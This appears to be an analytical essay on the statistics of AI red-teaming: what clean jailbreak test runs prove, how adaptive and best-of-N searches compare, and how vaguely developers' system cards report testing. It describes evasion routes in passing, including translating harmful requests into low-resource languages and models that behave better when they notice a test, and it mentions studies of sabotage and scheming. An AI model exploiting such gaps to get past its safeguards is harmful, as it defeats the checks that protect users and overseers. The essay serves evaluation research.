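Kaur derives the threshold τ from the relative harm of the two possible errors. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, τ should be 1/(L × the prior odds that the model is unsafe). A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a hundredfold shift in the odds, which takes 915 clean trials at a 1% rate. If the regulator starts out 90% sure that the model is unsafe, the prior odds are 9 and the requirement rises to 1,351 trials.

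### A clean run against a single failure

Kaur finds that, at a 1% failure rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. The arithmetic is right, although the result sounds paradoxical. In 520 prompts, the riskier model should fail about 5.2 times and the safer one about 2.6 times. Both runs have fewer failures than expected from either model, so both favour the safer one, by a factor of 6.8 for one failure and 13.7 for none.

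With 520 prompts, a single failure is evidence of risk only if the riskier model's failure rate is below about 0.27%. Above that rate, it is evidence that the model is the safer one. A clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure only if the riskier model's rate is above about 0.13%. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that is evidence of risk only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur notes that the meaning of a single failure reverses, but the abstract leaves this out of its comparison.

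The comparison also concerns only how often the model fails. One reproducible failure is enough to show that it can fail, apart from the risk of a false alarm. Kaur adds that a null result is nearly worthless for deciding whether the model can fail at all, however many trials there are, but this is true only while the number of trials times the failure rate stays small. Three million independent clean trials would favour a failure rate of zero over one in a million by a factor of 20.

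### When the search adapts

So far each trial has been one prompt from a fixed list. For a search that adapts, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that the whole procedure finds a failure in a riskier model, and q₀, the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. The likelihood ratio after n clean repetitions becomes [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

A procedure with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1 shifts the odds ninefold in one clean repetition. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a rate of one in 1,000. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the shift is only 1.5-fold, because the procedure breaks nearly every model and its failure to break this one is mostly luck. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a null result informative. (A caption in the paper puts two of these examples two orders of magnitude apart, but the figures beside it, 3.17 and 2.92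 bits, are nearly equal, since the weaker procedure ran five times and the stronger one once.)

The formula is easy to misuse by counting dependent attempts as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Krishnan and colleagues ran their joint search over text and sound with five random seeds, testing up to 32,000 strings in each run. If all five runs had been clean, counting each string as an independent trial would have put the failure rate below one in 53,000. But five clean runs would show only that a run's chance of success is below 45%, with 95% confidence.

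To measure q₁, a team needs a model it knows has the failure. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them. The measurement will be too high if the real target recognizes it is being tested and behaves better than the reference model would. Measuring q₀ is harder because the team needs a model it knows is acceptable, but an upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation.

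Kaur leaves open whether an adaptive search can find rare failures in far fewer attempts than random sampling, which needs about 1/p attempts to find a failure with probability p. In principle it can, for example if each token contributes to the loss independently, but how close a real speech model comes to that case is unknown. The limit of 1.4 in 100,000 therefore applies to fixed or random prompts, not to every search. Kaur also raises the opposite possibility, that further trials reveal little new because the model notices the test and adopts one strategy for all of it.

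### From a hit rate to a probability

For a team that wants to know whether any failure exists, q₁ is the search's hit rate, h, and q₀ is zero if the judge raises no false alarms. Suppose 900 of 1,000 similar models have a failure the team cares about. A search with h at 0.11, about what ARCA scored on planted GPT-2 problems, misses 801 of the 900 and finds nothing in the 100 sound models. Of the 901 models with null results, 801 have a failure, so a null result lowers the probability of failure only from 0.9 to 0.89. A search with h at 0.99 misses only nine, so 9 of the 109 models with null results have a failure, a probability of 0.08.

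| Probability of a failure before the search | After a null result, h = 0.11 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 8% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 0.1% |

A starting figure of 90% is reasonable for the claim that some input will jailbreak a model. Computer Weekly reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found every system it tested vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Xander Davies, who works there, says in *State of Jailbreaks*, "we still have jailbroken every model we've tried to test." The institute's red-teamers did need several hours to find a universal jailbreak for newer models, up from minutes for earlier ones. The starting figure could be much lower for a narrower claim, such as one about a single request and one recording.

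Coverage failures lower the hit rate too. If they account for 40% of the failing models, even a perfect search has a hit rate (h) of 0.6, and a null result lowers the probability that the model fails only from 90% to 78%.

### What restarts add

A team might try to raise h by running the search again. If 100 independent runs from random starting points all find nothing, the team can be 95% confident that a run's chance of success on this model is below 3%. This doesn't show whether the model has failures, since the chance could be low either because there are none or because very few starting points lead to them.

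Restarts also tend to share a bias. Each has its own random numbers, but they use the same program, the same loss and often the same recording. Whatever stops one run from finding a certain failure may stop them all. The size of this effect depends on something an average hit rate conceals. Here are three searches that each find half of all planted solutions in a single run:

| How the hit rate varies among problems | Chance that ten runs all miss | Probability of a failure after ten null runs, starting from 90% |
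|---|---|---|
| 50% on every problem | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 9% | 45% |
| 100% on half of them, 0% on the rest | 50% | 82% |

In the bottom row, nine of the ten runs added nothing. One run of a different method that found 40% of the remaining problems would lower the figure to 73%, which no number of further restarts could do.

A team can tell these cases apart by running its search twice on each planted problem. The share of problems that both runs miss is 25% in the top row, 33% in the middle row and 50% in the bottom row.

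Benchmarks have the same weakness when their prompts come from shared templates. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. In the middle row, where the correlation is one third, the correction reduces ten runs to 2.5 and gives an 18% chance of missing, twice the true figure.

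### A bound in favour of repeated sampling

Some theory is more encouraging. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a program that draws N candidate inputs from a fixed language model and keeps the one with the best score. They prove that the gap between this program and the best possible attacker is at most

D/(N − 1)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the best attacker's choices differ from what the language model usually writes. The gap shrinks to zero as N grows.

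The proof replaces each input's score with the logarithm of its rank, where the rank is the share of the language model's outputs that score lower. This leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. Keeping the best of N draws maximizes log-rank minus 1/(N − 1) times the divergence from the language model. The ideal attacker can't achieve a higher value of this quantity than the program, so its lead in log-rank is at most D/(N − 1), where D is the attacker's divergence from the language model. The argument is exact when no two inputs have the same score.

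Even when the gap in rank is small, a search can have almost no chance of finding a working attack. Suppose the language model writes a working attack once in a million draws, and the ideal attacker picks only from those. D is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. With 1,001 draws the gap is at most 0.0138, so the best candidate typically beats more than 98% of what the language model writes. But only the top 0.0001% work, and the chance of drawing at least one of them is 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the program needs about three million draws, as Kaur's formulas also imply.

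The theorem requires independent draws from one unchanging source, a reliable judge, and a finite D. If the ideal attacker uses inputs that the language model never generates, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem does not cover GCG and PGD because each of their steps depends on the previous one. Beetham and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for real systems.

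### What developers and official evaluators claim

In July 2026 OpenAI released two voice models, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), internal and external red-teamers worked in several languages to "stress test the models' safety training with no system level mitigations". The topics included impersonation, self-harm, scams and "audio-specific perturbations". After a baseline test and two further rounds, OpenAI concluded that the testing had "validated that the mitigations we built to address the identified issues are robust".

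That conclusion covers only the issues the red team had identified. Listing audio perturbations is useful, since many descriptions of red-teaming don't mention sound. But OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the team made, what search methods it used or whether anyone altered text and sound together. Without these details, readers can't apply any of the formulas above.

The card's automated tests have a similar gap. GPT-Live-1 scores 0.97 on spoken prompts about illicit behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. If the score is the share of safe answers, it could mean three failures in 100 prompts or 30 in 1,000. Three in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of 0.6% to 8.5%, while 30 in 1,000 narrows the range to roughly 2% to 4%.

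Google's wording is less specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) reports "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities", without saying which of them used sound or what they found. Google DeepMind's March card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (2026), a conversational voice model, used the same phrase. For the most severe risks, Google tested two more capable general models and inferred that the audio models were unlikely to be dangerous because they added no relevant abilities. That inference may be sound about what the audio models can do, but it doesn't show whether an altered recording can get past their safety training. Neither OpenAI's card nor the Gemini 3.5 Audio card describes its red-teaming as exhaustive.

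UK AISI has published null results with narrower wording, though not on speech. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found "no confirmed instances of research sabotage", but two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the work. A refused task gives a model little opportunity for sabotage, so there may be fewer informative trials than tasks. UK AISI also writes of its published capability tests that "to the best of our knowledge, no model has successfully cheated". Staff had read the transcripts by hand, and the institute acknowledges limits to what such a claim can guarantee.

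Older reports were no more precise. Kaur reviewed nine from 2023 to 2025 and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine reports gave enough information to tell how independent the trials were.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

Every calculation so far applies only to the kinds of input that the team sampled. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, shows how misleading a clean result can be for other kinds. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. The usual formula therefore puts its failure rate for English requests below 3.9% with 95% confidence. When given the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave unsafe answers in 35 of 375 attempts, or 9.3%.

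A program translated the requests and another judged the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. Still, the difference between English and the other languages is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gaikwad argues more broadly that a benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance, and a better search can't reveal that the list is incomplete. Similarly, cryptographers had studied the mathematics protecting cash machines, but when Ross Anderson surveyed actual fraud in the early 1990s, he found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation and exploited human procedures. Gaikwad accepts that developers can add harms to the list after incidents, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news.

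Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* describes "a comprehensive approach to stress test our systems against our policies and frameworks". Even comprehensive testing of this kind can only be as complete as the policies. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, which calls red-teaming "not a silver bullet", reports the criticism that in-house teams favour their developers' categories of harm over those that users might describe. It proposes public exercises as a remedy.

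In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in developers' formal commitments. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. According to the paper, California requires large developers to publish these frameworks, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice must supply them to the EU AI Office.

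In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They asked how strongly each test result supported the argument. Two of them weighed the evidence with formal probability methods and found the exercise valuable for making them look at it from different angles, but "the outputs were not directly useful". A red team that has to guess its hit rate will have the same difficulty. If it starts out 90% sure that a flaw exists and then finds none, it can end up 89% sure or 8% sure, depending on its guess.
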